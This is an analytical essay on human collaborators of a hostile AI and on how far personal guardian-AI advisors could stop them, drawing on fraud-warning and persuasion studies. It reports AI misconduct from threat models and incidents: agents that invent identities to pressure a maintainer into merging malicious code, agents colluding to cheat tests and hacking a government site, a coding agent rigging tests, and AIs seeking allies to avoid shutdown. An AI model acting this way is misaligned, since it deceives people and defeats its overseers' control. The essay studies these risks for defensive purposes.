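# Willing human collaborators of a hostile AI and the limits of protective advisors

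## What a hostile AI would want from people, and what a protective advisor is

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term covers minor cases, such as a coding agent that rigs a test so that its broken program seems to pass, as well as serious ones. A hostile AI is a misaligned AI that acts against people's interests and resists correction. In many accounts of how such a system could do serious damage, it deceives or frightens people into doing what it cannot do itself. One proposed defence is to give everyone a personal AI advisor that would spot the manipulation and warn its user. If everyone had a trustworthy advisor that could do this, who could a hostile AI still recruit?

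The most obvious collaborators are people who would help a hostile AI knowing well enough what it is. Some might do it for money, some because they want what the AI would bring about, and some because they have grown attached to it. How much they matter depends first on what the AI would need a person for.

### Why software might need people

An AI system acting on its own account faces several mundane obstacles, the first being that it has no legal identity. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece about hacking by AI agents, argues that nobody can put software on trial because it "isn't a legal person". For the same reason, an AI can't own a building or sign a lease in its own name. It also needs somebody to carry machines in and plug them in. Some actions require the agreement of whoever holds a particular job, such as a reviewer who approves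 a change to a program or an official who signs an order. Access here means any position, skill or possession that makes a person's help useful to a hostile AI, and most people have little of it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) supposes AIs that are only about as capable as skilled human workers, but very numerous. By the cost estimates he borrows, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. These copies would run on servers that people can switch off, so AIs that meant to overpower humanity would first need somewhere to run where nobody would shut them down. Human allies are one way to get this, since they could rent servers and acquire property with money the AIs had helped them make. Because the site would officially belong to a person, the authorities could find the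 danger very hard to detect.

Karnofsky's list of ways to win such allies runs through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and it ends with "genuine promises". The AIs would say that they will probably end up in charge, and that "we'll treat you better when we do". The promise is a different kind of thing from the rest of the list. An advisor can expose a lie, and it can tell a frightened person where to get help, but an offer that the AI sincerely means contains no lie to expose. (Whether the AI could or would keep its word later is another matter, and the ally would have no court in which to enforce it.)

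Karnofsky describes routes a hostile AI could take without a human accomplice, such as using a company's servers for its own purposes while appearing to work for the company. Today's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, already get a good deal from people in the ordinary course of work, without recruiting anyone. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, as saying that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", meaning tasks, credentials, tools or access. At the other extreme, an AI with the superhuman powers that Karnofsky sets aside might design its own weapons and get whatever else it wanted by hacking. Willing collaborators seem to matter most when an AI is capable enough to make good use of a human ally but not yet capable enough to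 do without one.

### Willing, unwitting and coerced helpers

A willing collaborator is a person who helps a hostile AI without being forced, knowing that it is an AI and that it is acting against other people's interests. An example is a technician who learns that a developer is trying to shut down an AI system, accepts the system's offer of a share in future profits, and rents the servers it asks for.

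An unwitting helper does not know what they are helping. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how an AI agent tried to create one in July 2026, during a hacking test AISI was running. The agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer would have become an unwitting helper by approving it, but caught the code and refused.

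A coerced helper acts because of threats or blackmail. For example, an engineer might unlock an account because an AI has threatened to reveal an affair. The engineer may know exactly what is going on, so a willing collaborator has to be someone who knows and is not being coerced.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. A person may know that they are talking to an AI but not that its developers have lost control of it. They may know both, and that other people stand to be hurt, and still be badly wrong about what will follow. To meet the definition of a willing collaborator, a person must know a good deal about the present situation but doesn't have to know what will happen next.

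Karnofsky expects that if AIs defeated humanity, they would by default run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might not include beauty or preventing suffering. He is answering the objection that such a defeat might be fine, or even good, because AIs may have rights too. He grants that they may, and says he would welcome a compromise that respected those rights. If he is right about the default, someone who helped the AIs in the hope of kind and wise successors would be a willing collaborator acting on a false forecast.

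Better information might still stop a person who willingly helps a hostile AI. An endorsed choice is one the person would still stand by after informed reflection. Some willing collaboration would fail that test because the helper believed a bad prediction or never thought about the victims, but some would pass. The two cases look the same from outside, at least until someone gives the helper the missing facts and sees what they do.

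### The protective advisor

A protective advisor, also called a guardian assistant or guardian angel, is a personal AI assistant that watches for manipulation or serious mistakes and warns its user. Designs can differ in how much of the user's life they see and in what they may do unasked. When a message or an offer arrives, the advisor compares it with what it can find out about the sender and with the user's goals, and speaks up if something seems wrong. Such a warning could be enough to protect an open-source maintainer facing a crowd of invented colleagues. It would help the blackmailed engineer less, since he already knows he is in trouble, though the advisor could suggest a way out that doesn't involve obeying. The technician who has taken the AI's offer would learn nothing from the warning, except perhaps how the arrangement will end. All of this assumes that the advisor is itself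 trustworthy, which may be too optimistic. Karnofsky thinks a population of hostile AIs would be especially likely to succeed if most of the AIs that people turned to for help were coordinating with it.

### What the helper values

In April 2025, Pilot Pillow, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can), published an essay about willing collaborators titled *A.I love you: AGI and Human Traitors*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The forum files the essay under *April Fools' Day*, its collection of jokes and hoaxes, and Pilot Pillow calls it half serious. Its serious complaint is that people who imagine an AI catastrophe picture an AI that acts alone, or one that manipulates people who would refuse to help if they understood. The essay adds a third possibility,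 an AI with human supporters who would keep helping after its purpose became known.

Pilot Pillow divides these supporters into "rationalists", who agree with the AI's goal, and "believers", who care about the AI itself but not much about what it wants. In its example, an AI tasked with making paperclips concludes that nuclear blackmail is the best way to do so. The rationalists think the AI having a nuclear monopoly is better than the current state of the world, and they count world peace as a bonus. The believers have no interest in paperclips and support the AI out of loyalty. Pilot Pillow considers the believers more dangerous, because an AI that had kept someone company for years would know what moves them, and little about that person would stand out beforehand.

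This evidence is thin. The essay relies on examples such as Neuro-sama, an AI entertainer with an anime avatar and more than 300,000 followers on the streaming site Twitch, but a follower count doesn't measure what the followers would do for her. Pilot Pillow acknowledges that the draft sat unpublished for about two years because its author could not satisfactorily estimate the size of the pool, meaning everyone who would act as a willing collaborator if asked. It was eventually published without an estimate. Pilot Pillow suggests that making one would require data from companion chatbot services on how millions of users come to feel about their chatbots over long periods. The essay does give a reason to think the pool isn't empty.

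The essay's division also leaves out people who would help a hostile AI for money, and it requires too much of the rationalists. Hardly anyone shares a paperclip-maker's final goal, but people can be useful to the AI without sharing it. Someone who wants a particular government to fall, or a former employer to suffer, may gladly work with an AI whose aims they would find absurd, as long as the next few steps are the same.

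It seems better to sort helpers by whether they value the pay, the outcome, or the AI itself. The outcome group is broad, including both people with a grievance and people with a theory, such as accelerationism (the view that AI development should go as fast as possible with few or no restraints) or successionism (the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity). Holding either view is very different from helping a hostile AI. People who value the AI itself are usually attached to an AI persona (the stable character, with a name, voice and manner, that an AI system presents to a user).

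Sorting collaborators by motive is useful because it suggests what would make a given person stop. Someone who helps for pay might stop if offered more money elsewhere, or if shown good evidence that the AI won't pay. Someone who wants a particular outcome might stop on learning that the AI will bring about a different one, or that there is another way to get the same outcome. Someone devoted to the AI itself might carry on despite learning any of this. They wouldn't accept a second system with identical abilities as a substitute, just as people don't accept an equally talented stranger in place of a friend.

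Real motives will be mixed, as Pilot Pillow also allows, and a person may start with one and slide into another. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these motives among employees of AI laboratories. A few ambitious employees might compromise security for extreme personal gain, and others might sincerely come to believe that the AI deserves moral concern and freedom.

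### The record by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI agents would take harmful actions nobody had asked for, and that they would cooperate with one another to do so. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The scheme grew to include an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Live Science reports that another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public spending on health, broke into an Australian government website when it met obstacles.

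In the AISI case, testers ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber misuse filters off. Agents acted outside the scope of their task in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

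The accomplices in these episodes were all software, and the people were either targets or the ones who noticed. News searches in late 2026 found no case of a person knowingly helping an AI that was acting against its developers. Some cases may never have reached the news, since the helper would have good reason to keep quiet and an embarrassed employer might too.

A bigger reason not to rely on the absence of willing collaborators is that people have had so little opportunity to collaborate. The agents in the AISI test were trying to solve a set problem, and AISI is not certain when, if ever, they understood that they were dealing with the real world. The agent that needed a person's approval tried to get it by pretending to be several other people. People cannot knowingly help an AI that hides what it is. Nobody yet knows what they would do if an AI told them openly what it was and made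 them a serious offer.

The closest thing to a willing collaborator is a man who tried to rescue an AI, though no one has shown that it had a plan for him to join. *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, Gold's report for CNN, describes James, a married technology worker in upstate New York who is identified by his middle name. In May 2025 he began holding thought experiments with ChatGPT about the nature of AI. By June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison", and he spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system. He now says he was in an AI-induced delusion.

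James does not meet the definition, because he believed he was saving a captive being and nothing in his account suggests he thought it meant harm to anyone. But he did act on the third motive, care for the AI itself. He had a job and a family, and no one had threatened or paid him, yet he spent his own money trying to free it from what he took to be confinement.

James stopped believing that he had to rescue his chatbot after he read a *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks, who had been through something similar. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he recognised his own story a few paragraphs in. A good advisor might have shown him something like that article in May, so his case counts in favour of advisors, at least for people whose devotion rests on a mistake. His friends had been no help, because they knew that he was excited about a project with AI but had no idea how involved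 he was.

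## How a protective advisor works and why it needs a willing user

A protective advisor with access to James's messages would have seen what his friends missed and could have spoken up in the first week. Two recent proposals describe in some detail how such an advisor might work. Both rely on the user's cooperation at almost every step, which isn't much of a problem as long as the user wants the protection.

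### An advisor that watches for mistakes

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines five tools that would help people make decisions they would later endorse. One is a "guardian angel" that runs constantly on top of a person's email, chat, documents and phone.

The advisor first takes in context, including what the user has just typed, who will receive it, how the two know each other, and what the user has already committed to. Much of this is private, so Forethought would keep it on the user's own device where possible. Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) then check the material for common problems, such as legal, financial or ethical ones. Other classifiers check for signs that the user is too tired, hurried or upset to decide well.

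The advisor then chooses how strongly to intervene. If the problem looks minor, it may do nothing or show a small visual cue that the user can expand. If the problem looks more serious, it can ask a question or two, or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. The strongest intervention is an optional alert to a trusted third party. The advisor also offers one-click alternatives, such as postponing the decision or asking someone else to review it. An early version might just be an email plug-in that detects an angry message and suggests waiting before sending it.

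Suppose the technician from the earlier example, who rents servers for an AI in return for a share of future profits, has a guardian angel on his email. The legal, financial and ethical classifiers should all react to the AI's offer, since none of them depends on what the technician wants. He reads the full warning, finds that he already knew everything in it, and rents the servers. If he had expected the warning, he might have kept the conversation on a device the advisor couldn't monitor.

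The advisor could work only if he was willing to install it, connect his accounts and act on what it told him. Forethought intends this, since it wants the tools to inform people and leave the choice to them. It calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate their users "fallen angels". It grants that people can make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for the world. Still, it is inclined to think that things go better overall if people decide well by their own standards. That may well be right as a general policy, but the willing collaborator is one of the cases where it goes wrong.

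Forethought also expects that many people won't care enough to seek out such tools, and that people will use them only if they trust them a great deal. The same note discusses an AI coach for self-reflection. Forethought says that some of the people who would gain most from the coach may be among the least likely to adopt it, because their fixed beliefs keep them from starting. It worries especially about decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories. Forethought makes this point only about the coach, but the guardian angel could easily have the same problem, and these decision-makers also have unusually good access.

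Employers are a partial exception to the need for a willing user. Forethought suggests that the first customers for guardian angels might be organisations in fields such as finance or law that want to avoid expensive errors. A bank could put an advisor on its staff's work accounts whether or not each employee wanted one, but the advisor would see only those accounts.

### An advisor that copies its user

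The second design is more ambitious and ties the advisor much more closely to one person. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), an independent writer on AI, proposes training a language model to imitate a single user's personality, values and preferences. He was still revising the essay in June 2026.

Gwern got the idea partly from a relative. He needed to phone his great-aunt about borrowing her driveway and kept finding her voicemail full. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. The great-aunt got so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the phone and screened everything through her daughter. Gwern wondered why he should expect to do any better once AI systems were running the scams.

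His answer is roughly to give everyone a daughter like that, in the form of a model that thinks as they do. Training starts from a language model that can take on many personalities, unlike a standard chatbot, which has one fixed manner. The developer trains it on whatever the user has written, such as emails and chat logs, until it can predict what the user would say. The model also interviews the user, picking the questions whose answers it finds hardest to predict. It then works on the user's behalf and asks when it is unsure. It trains on every answer, so it shouldn't need to ask the same thing twice.

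Part of the copy's job is to screen all incoming messages for attacks, including elaborate ones in which many fake sources back each other up. An ordinary chatbot is bad at this because it will follow instructions in almost any text it reads. Gwern speculates that a model that knows whose interests it serves would read and judge a message rather than obey it, much as a person treats a phishing email. He may be too hopeful, because a hostile AI could try to pass off its own messages as evidence about what the user really wants, and a system that is always learning about its user's wishes might be especially vulnerable to that.

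Gwern considers the copy trustworthy because it shares its user's values and goals. Under a firm principle he calls "mental sovereignty", the developer must not build in any guidance that doesn't come from the user. He thinks company rules and ideas of social harmony may have a place in other AI systems, but not in this one. He adds that the ethics of the user, or "principal", are "not the GA-developer's problem" (GA stands for guardian angel).

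A willing collaborator's advisor would therefore be on the collaborator's side. Forethought's version would at least have given the technician an ethical warning. A faithful copy of the technician would consider the same offer a good deal, and might check the terms and ask for a larger share. If his worried sister wrote to him about it, the copy could classify her message as a nuisance.

This is a little less bleak than it sounds, because Gwern also wants the copy to help its user develop morally, and a good interviewer can make people notice that they don't believe what they thought they did. He says the design can't solve the larger problem of aligning AI, and offers it as one layer in a society-wide defence. It also wouldn't reach everyone soon. As of mid-2026, he thought a designer should plan for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, sell first to people such as executives and researchers,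 and move to cheaper versions later.

### The argument from consent

Both designs suggest the same argument against relying on advisors to stop willing collaborators:

1. A protective advisor affects a choice only if the person has an advisor, lets it see what bears on the choice, and acts on its warning.
2. A warning gives the person a reason to stop by showing that the choice is worse, by the person's own values, than it looked.
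3. A willing collaborator already knows that he is helping an AI that acts against other people's interests, and helping still comes out best by his own values.
4. So a correct warning gives him no new reason to stop, and he has some reason to keep the advisor out of the matter.
5. Therefore, giving everyone a protective advisor would do little to stop willing collaborators.

The first premise describes both designs fairly, except for the optional alert to a third party and anything else an advisor might do against its user's wishes. The second and third look plausible but are too strong. Before explaining why, we consider how large the gap between ordinary targets and collaborators would be if the argument were sound.

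### A simple model of protection

The first premise names three conditions, and an advisor protects only when all three hold. So one can write:

protection = chance of having an advisor × share of relevant contacts it sees × chance that the person heeds a correct warning

Every number in the table is invented. An ordinary target is someone who would not help a hostile AI if they understood what was going on.

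| | Has an advisor | Contacts it sees | Heeds a correct warning | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary target, universal adoption | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Willing collaborator | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Willing collaborator, universal adoption | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The advisor would protect about 580 of every thousand ordinary targets, and giving everybody an advisor would raise that to 720. It would stop about five of every thousand willing collaborators, and universal adoption would raise that to about six. A campaign to hand out advisors could therefore be a great success by most measures and still have almost no effect on willing collaborators.

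The model also gives an idea of which improvements would help most. If a collaborator's advisor saw 90% of the relevant contacts instead of 30%, protection would rise from 0.005 to about 0.014. If the advisor's coverage stayed the same but the collaborator heeded one warning in five instead of one in fifty, protection would rise to about 0.05. The second change would help more but is probably harder to bring about.

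The model is crude in at least two ways that flatter the advisor. It assumes that the advisor gives a correct warning whenever it sees a relevant contact, though a hostile AI would presumably work hard to look harmless. It also covers a single attempt. An ordinary target who has an advisor gets through one attempt with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but if five attempts were independent of each other, the advisor would stop all five only about 19% of the time. (They wouldn't really be independent. Someone who has heeded one warning about a sender will probably be warier of the next message, and someone who has ignored one may be easier to reach again.)

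### How often people heed warnings

Of the three factors, the chance that a user heeds a warning has the most evidence. Much of it comes from fraud in which a criminal deceives people into sending money from their own accounts, for instance by posing as a seller or a tax office. The victim makes the payment, so a bank that suspects fraud has to get the victim to stop, much as a protective advisor would.

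Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several kinds of warning in an online experiment with a mock banking app. They randomly assigned 8,958 British adults to one of eight versions of the app. Each participant completed three payment tasks, such as paying for a laptop from an online seller. One of the payment requests was fraudulent, and participants had a financial incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraud.

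The standard version carried warnings like those banks already used, and 22% of the people who saw it paid the fraudster. Adding messages about how much they stood to lose reduced this to about 18%, but the effect was no longer significant when the fraud came in the third task. Showing warnings only for suspicious payments made no significant difference by itself. Adding prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing the payment did reduce fraud. With both the buttons and the targeted warnings, only 4% paid the fraudster, but the share of genuine payments that people completed also fell, from 57% to 50%.

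These results give a rough check on the invented 0.8. Compared with the standard app, the best version stopped 81% of the people who would otherwise have paid, and the messages about losses stopped 18%. Using these figures as the model's chance of heeding a warning gives ordinary targets a protection of 0.13 to 0.58. So 0.8 is realistic for a very well-designed warning but far too high for a mediocre one. It could be too high even for the well-designed one, because participants knew from the start that some of the requests might be fraudulent, and they had no real criminal on the phone hurrying them.

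Results from a real bank are less encouraging. In December 2023 Santander began asking British customers who were paying for something on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person. If they said no, the bank stopped the payment. Santander's *Over 1,800 customers saved from potential Facebook Marketplace scams* reports that the bank had initially stopped 9,849 customers by the following May. Of these, 1,899 gave up on the payment, and the other 7,950 (81%) changed their answer to say they had seen the item, and paid.

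The 81% doesn't measure how often people override correct warnings, because the warning was a false alarm for most of the people it stopped. Only about 3% of those who changed their answer later reported a scam. (Santander puts the number at 240 in one place and 263 in another.) Some may have gone to look at the item in the meantime, and many others probably lied to the bank about a purchase that turned out fine. The warning did pick out riskier payments. By subtraction, only about half a percent of the customers who had said from the start that they had seen the item reported a scam.

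At least some people go ahead with a payment despite a specific warning. In one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles disputes between customers and banks, a man identified as Mr A had paid by bank transfer for a phone that the seller wouldn't let him see. His bank had warned him about that specific type of scam, including the risk of paying before the item arrived.

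In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt used data that Firefox and Chrome collect automatically to observe more than 25 million security warnings in ordinary use. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They also clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the system that secures connections to websites. In Chrome they clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013).

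The gap between the two browsers probably has several causes. According to the security news site Threatpost, Chrome users could get past the SSL warning with one click, whereas Firefox users needed three, and Firefox could remember exceptions to avoid repeating warnings. The researchers couldn't say how many of Chrome's warnings were valid. The numbers are also old. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) notes that better designs had raised the share of people who heeded browser warnings, although many people apparently still didn't understand them.

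Failing to understand a warning is very different from defying it. British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, but Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring confirmation of payee warnings* reports that only 24% of people would recognise a "No match" message as a sign of a possible scam. Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults, commissioned by a seller of anti-fraud products, in which a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. People will probably read and understand a personal advisor's warnings more often, because it can explain them and tailor them to each user.

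Some warnings clearly change what people do. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that over two months, customers of the Australian bank abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after scam alerts, though it doesn't give the number of customers who saw an alert and paid anyway. *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*, by the consultancy The Decision Lab, attributes a 75% fall in risky transfers to letters that an Australian regulator sent to likely fraud victims. If that figure is accurate, a warning can work even on people a fraudster has already deceived.

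No experiment has given correct warnings to people who knew they were helping a hostile AI and wanted to help it. Practically nobody in the payment studies wanted the fraudster to have their money, so heeding the warning was in their own interest, and many of them still paid. A warning would probably do worse when it goes against what a person wants. The browser users are perhaps a little closer to the willing collaborator, since they wanted to reach a website and the warning was in the way. But they mostly thought that nothing bad would happen, whereas the collaborator knows that something bad may well happen to other people. The 0.02 in the model is therefore a guess. The evidence supports its direction, but the true figure could be several times larger without contradicting any of the findings above.

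### What a true warning can change

The consent argument assumes that a warning works by giving someone new information, and that a willing collaborator already has all the information that matters. Suppose first that people choose whichever option ranks best by their own values, given what they believe. A true warning then changes their choice only if it changes which option ranks best.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the technician values the promised share of the profits at 100 points, believes there is a 60% chance that the AI will pay, and subtracts 20 points for the trouble and risk of renting the servers. Helping is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 points to him and refusing is worth nothing, so he helps. His advisor then shows him good evidence that the AI will probably never pay. If this lowers his estimate to 30%, helping is still worth 10 points and he goes ahead. If it lowers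 his estimate to 10%, helping is worth −10 points and he refuses. The warning is true in both cases, but it changes his decision only if it brings his estimate below 20%.

A second technician hates the developer and would get 50 points of satisfaction from thwarting it. Even if he became certain that the AI would never pay him, helping would still be worth 50 − 20 = 30 points. Nothing he learns about the money can change his decision, though learning that the plan won't hurt the developer might. Telling either man about the people who would suffer makes a difference only if he cares about them.

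So the third premise of the consent argument confuses knowing what one is helping with knowing what will result, and a willing collaborator may know only the first. Each of the common motives comes with its own typical mistakes, and an advisor can still influence a collaborator whose mistake matters to his decision. An advisor can also influence someone who can barely decide. If the first technician had initially put his chance of payment at 25%, helping would have been worth only 5 points, and a small piece of bad news would have been enough to change his mind.

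The advisor's being on the user's side may even help here. The technician has less reason to discount a warning from a system that serves his goal of getting rich, and has concluded that he won't, than one from the developer that wants to shut the AI down. Gwern's copy, which looked like the more dangerous design for a collaborator to own, might therefore be the better one for a collaborator who is about to be cheated. Both designs have more difficulty with a person who has the facts right and has made up his mind.

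People also don't always do what ranks best by their own values, so the second premise goes too far. The buttons in the banking experiment gave nobody new information about the payment. Akesson and colleagues suggest that a clear way out helps people who already distrust the request but can't bring themselves to stop, and that a delay removes the pressure of a deadline. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) is consistent with this, as it found that urgency was the clearest immediate signal that a victim would pay. It says that cooling-off periods and better-timed warnings still need to be tested in trials.

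A hostile AI in a hurry might put the same sort of pressure on a possible collaborator. An advisor that persuaded him to wait a day before answering could then do some good, even if it told him nothing new. The delay would work on someone who had agreed in a rush, but someone who had been hoping for such an offer for years would probably still accept.

### Manufactured willingness

The definition of a willing collaborator covers anyone who is willing when they help, regardless of how they became willing. If a hostile AI found too few ready helpers, it might try to manipulate people who would at first have refused. Those it won over would then count as willing collaborators, but until that point an advisor would have had the same chance of protecting them as it has with any other target of manipulation.

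Suppose manipulation had produced half of all willing collaborators, and an advisor in place beforehand would have protected those people at the ordinary rate of 58%. Advisors would then prevent 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 29%, of the collaboration. If manipulation had produced only one collaborator in ten, they would prevent about 6%. Nobody knows the real share, and it affects the result more than any plausible improvement in adoption would.

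It also means timing matters. A warning in May would have reached James before he had decided anything, whereas an advisor he installed in June would have been advising someone who already believed he had a captive to free.

An advisor would probably do worse against slow persuasion than against a scam. Forethought's guardian angel looks for the moment when its user is about to do something he may regret. A user who comes to admire an AI over hundreds of friendly conversations may not reach such a moment until near the end. To notice the change, the advisor would have to compare him with the person he was a year ago. It would then have to decide whether someone had manipulated him or he had changed his mind for good reasons, which he could also have first heard from an AI.

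A copy of the user has its own version of this problem because it keeps learning. As his values shifted, the copy would train on what he now said and shift with him, so by the time he was willing to help the hostile AI, the copy's advice would favor helping too. Gwern wants the system to keep a complete chronological log, with nothing ever deleted, so that the developer can retrain the model from it whenever necessary. A possible remedy, which Gwern doesn't suggest, is to train a second copy on only the older part of this log and have it assess the newer part. The user would have to agree to this, ideally before anyone had started trying to influence him.

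## What an advisor can do against its user's wishes

When a user has read the warning and still intends to go ahead, an advisor could try to dissuade him, refuse to help, or tell someone else. Gwern's rule against any guidance that doesn't come from the user seems to forbid at least refusing and telling someone else. Other developers may be less strict, and some AI companies already do both.

### Talking the user out of it

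Dissuasion takes longer than a warning, because the advisor asks the user why he wants to help the AI and answers the reasons he gives. The best evidence that this can work comes from research on conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought facts could hardly change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss a theory they held with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

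*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The basic finding is probably sound. It also held up across most of the eight versions of the conversation in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people.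 *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended it to antisemitic beliefs.

A willing collaborator's beliefs would probably concern something new, on which nobody has had decades to collect counter-evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Within days of each event, they recruited Americans who held conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Talking to an AI about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with an unrelated chat, and a static list of facts lowered it much less. When little was known about the attacker, the AI relied less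 on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

The lasting effects were mixed. A second attempt on Trump's life followed two months after the first, and participants who had talked to the AI had about half the odds, compared with other participants, of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no clear effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

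Seven points would matter mostly to people who are already close to changing their minds. The technician who put his chance of payment at 60% would still help the AI at 53%, since he refuses only below 20%. If he had started at 25%, seven points would be enough. (Confidence in a conspiracy theory isn't the same thing as an estimated probability, and an average hides how much individuals vary, so this is only a rough guide.)

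All these conversations were about what had happened, but dissuading a collaborator might mean changing what he wants to happen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on that. It compares AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants discussed what British policy should be. The debaters moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

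Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI's lead over coached debaters to the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation. The lead vanished when they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at telling them apart. This is a problem for a protective advisor, because a hostile AI arguing the other side would be just as fluent and wouldn't have to be truthful. An advisor could also overwhelm its user with claims until he gave up, but that is roughly what it was supposed to protect him from.

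The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An advisor could return to the subject every day, but so could the hostile AI, and nobody has shown that repetition would keep the effect going.

None of these experiments recruited people committed to harmful action. Costello, Rabb and colleagues measured support for political violence in the Kirk experiment and found no change, but support was already so low that it had little room to fall. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, describes the possibilities of using chatbots to prevent violent extremism as "largely empirically untested".

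The closest thing to a test is a trial of Aldous, a chatbot made by the company Mythos Labs. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes its use in 2025 with 52 former members of Islamic State and two other groups in Indonesia and the Philippines. By the company's internal figures, 61% showed lower risk after three months and none showed higher risk. These figures are weak evidence because the participants had already entered rehabilitation programmes and had good reason to appear reformed, and because Aldous itself generates risk assessments. Actual reoffending would be a better measure, but Champion points out that so few convicted terrorists return to terrorism that a small trial could hardly detect an improvement.

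An advisor also can't dissuade a user who stops talking to it. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers see getting people to engage willingly as the challenge. All the persuasion experiments used volunteers, whereas a collaborator who finds his advisor tiresome can end the conversation.

### Declining to help

Mainstream assistants already refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or merely angry talk about violence from talk that is moving towards a real threat, and to set limits on the latter. An advisor could likewise refuse some requests from a user who was helping a hostile AI. The technician's advisor might decline to compare server prices, fill in the rental forms, or pay the bill from an account it manages.

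But to refuse, the advisor has to know what the servers are for. Renting a server is ordinary, so if the technician asks only for a price comparison, the advisor has no reason to refuse. Much of what a hostile AI would want from a person, such as signing a lease or receiving a delivery, looks just as innocent to an advisor that sees only one step.

Assistants also differ widely in what they will go along with. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, tested how chatbots respond to users who seem to be radicalising. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) classes about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems as high risk, compared with 162 out of 180 responses from Gab.ai, a chatbot from the social network Gab.

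Mainstream chatbots looked much worse in another test. In late 2025 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as distressed teenagers who seemed to be considering violence, and asked ten widely used chatbots for information. Eight of the ten assisted most of the time, according to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. The two tests can't be compared directly, because ISD rated the risk of radicalisation while CNN looked for information someone could act on. But a user who is refused by one chatbot evidently has a fair chance of getting help from another.

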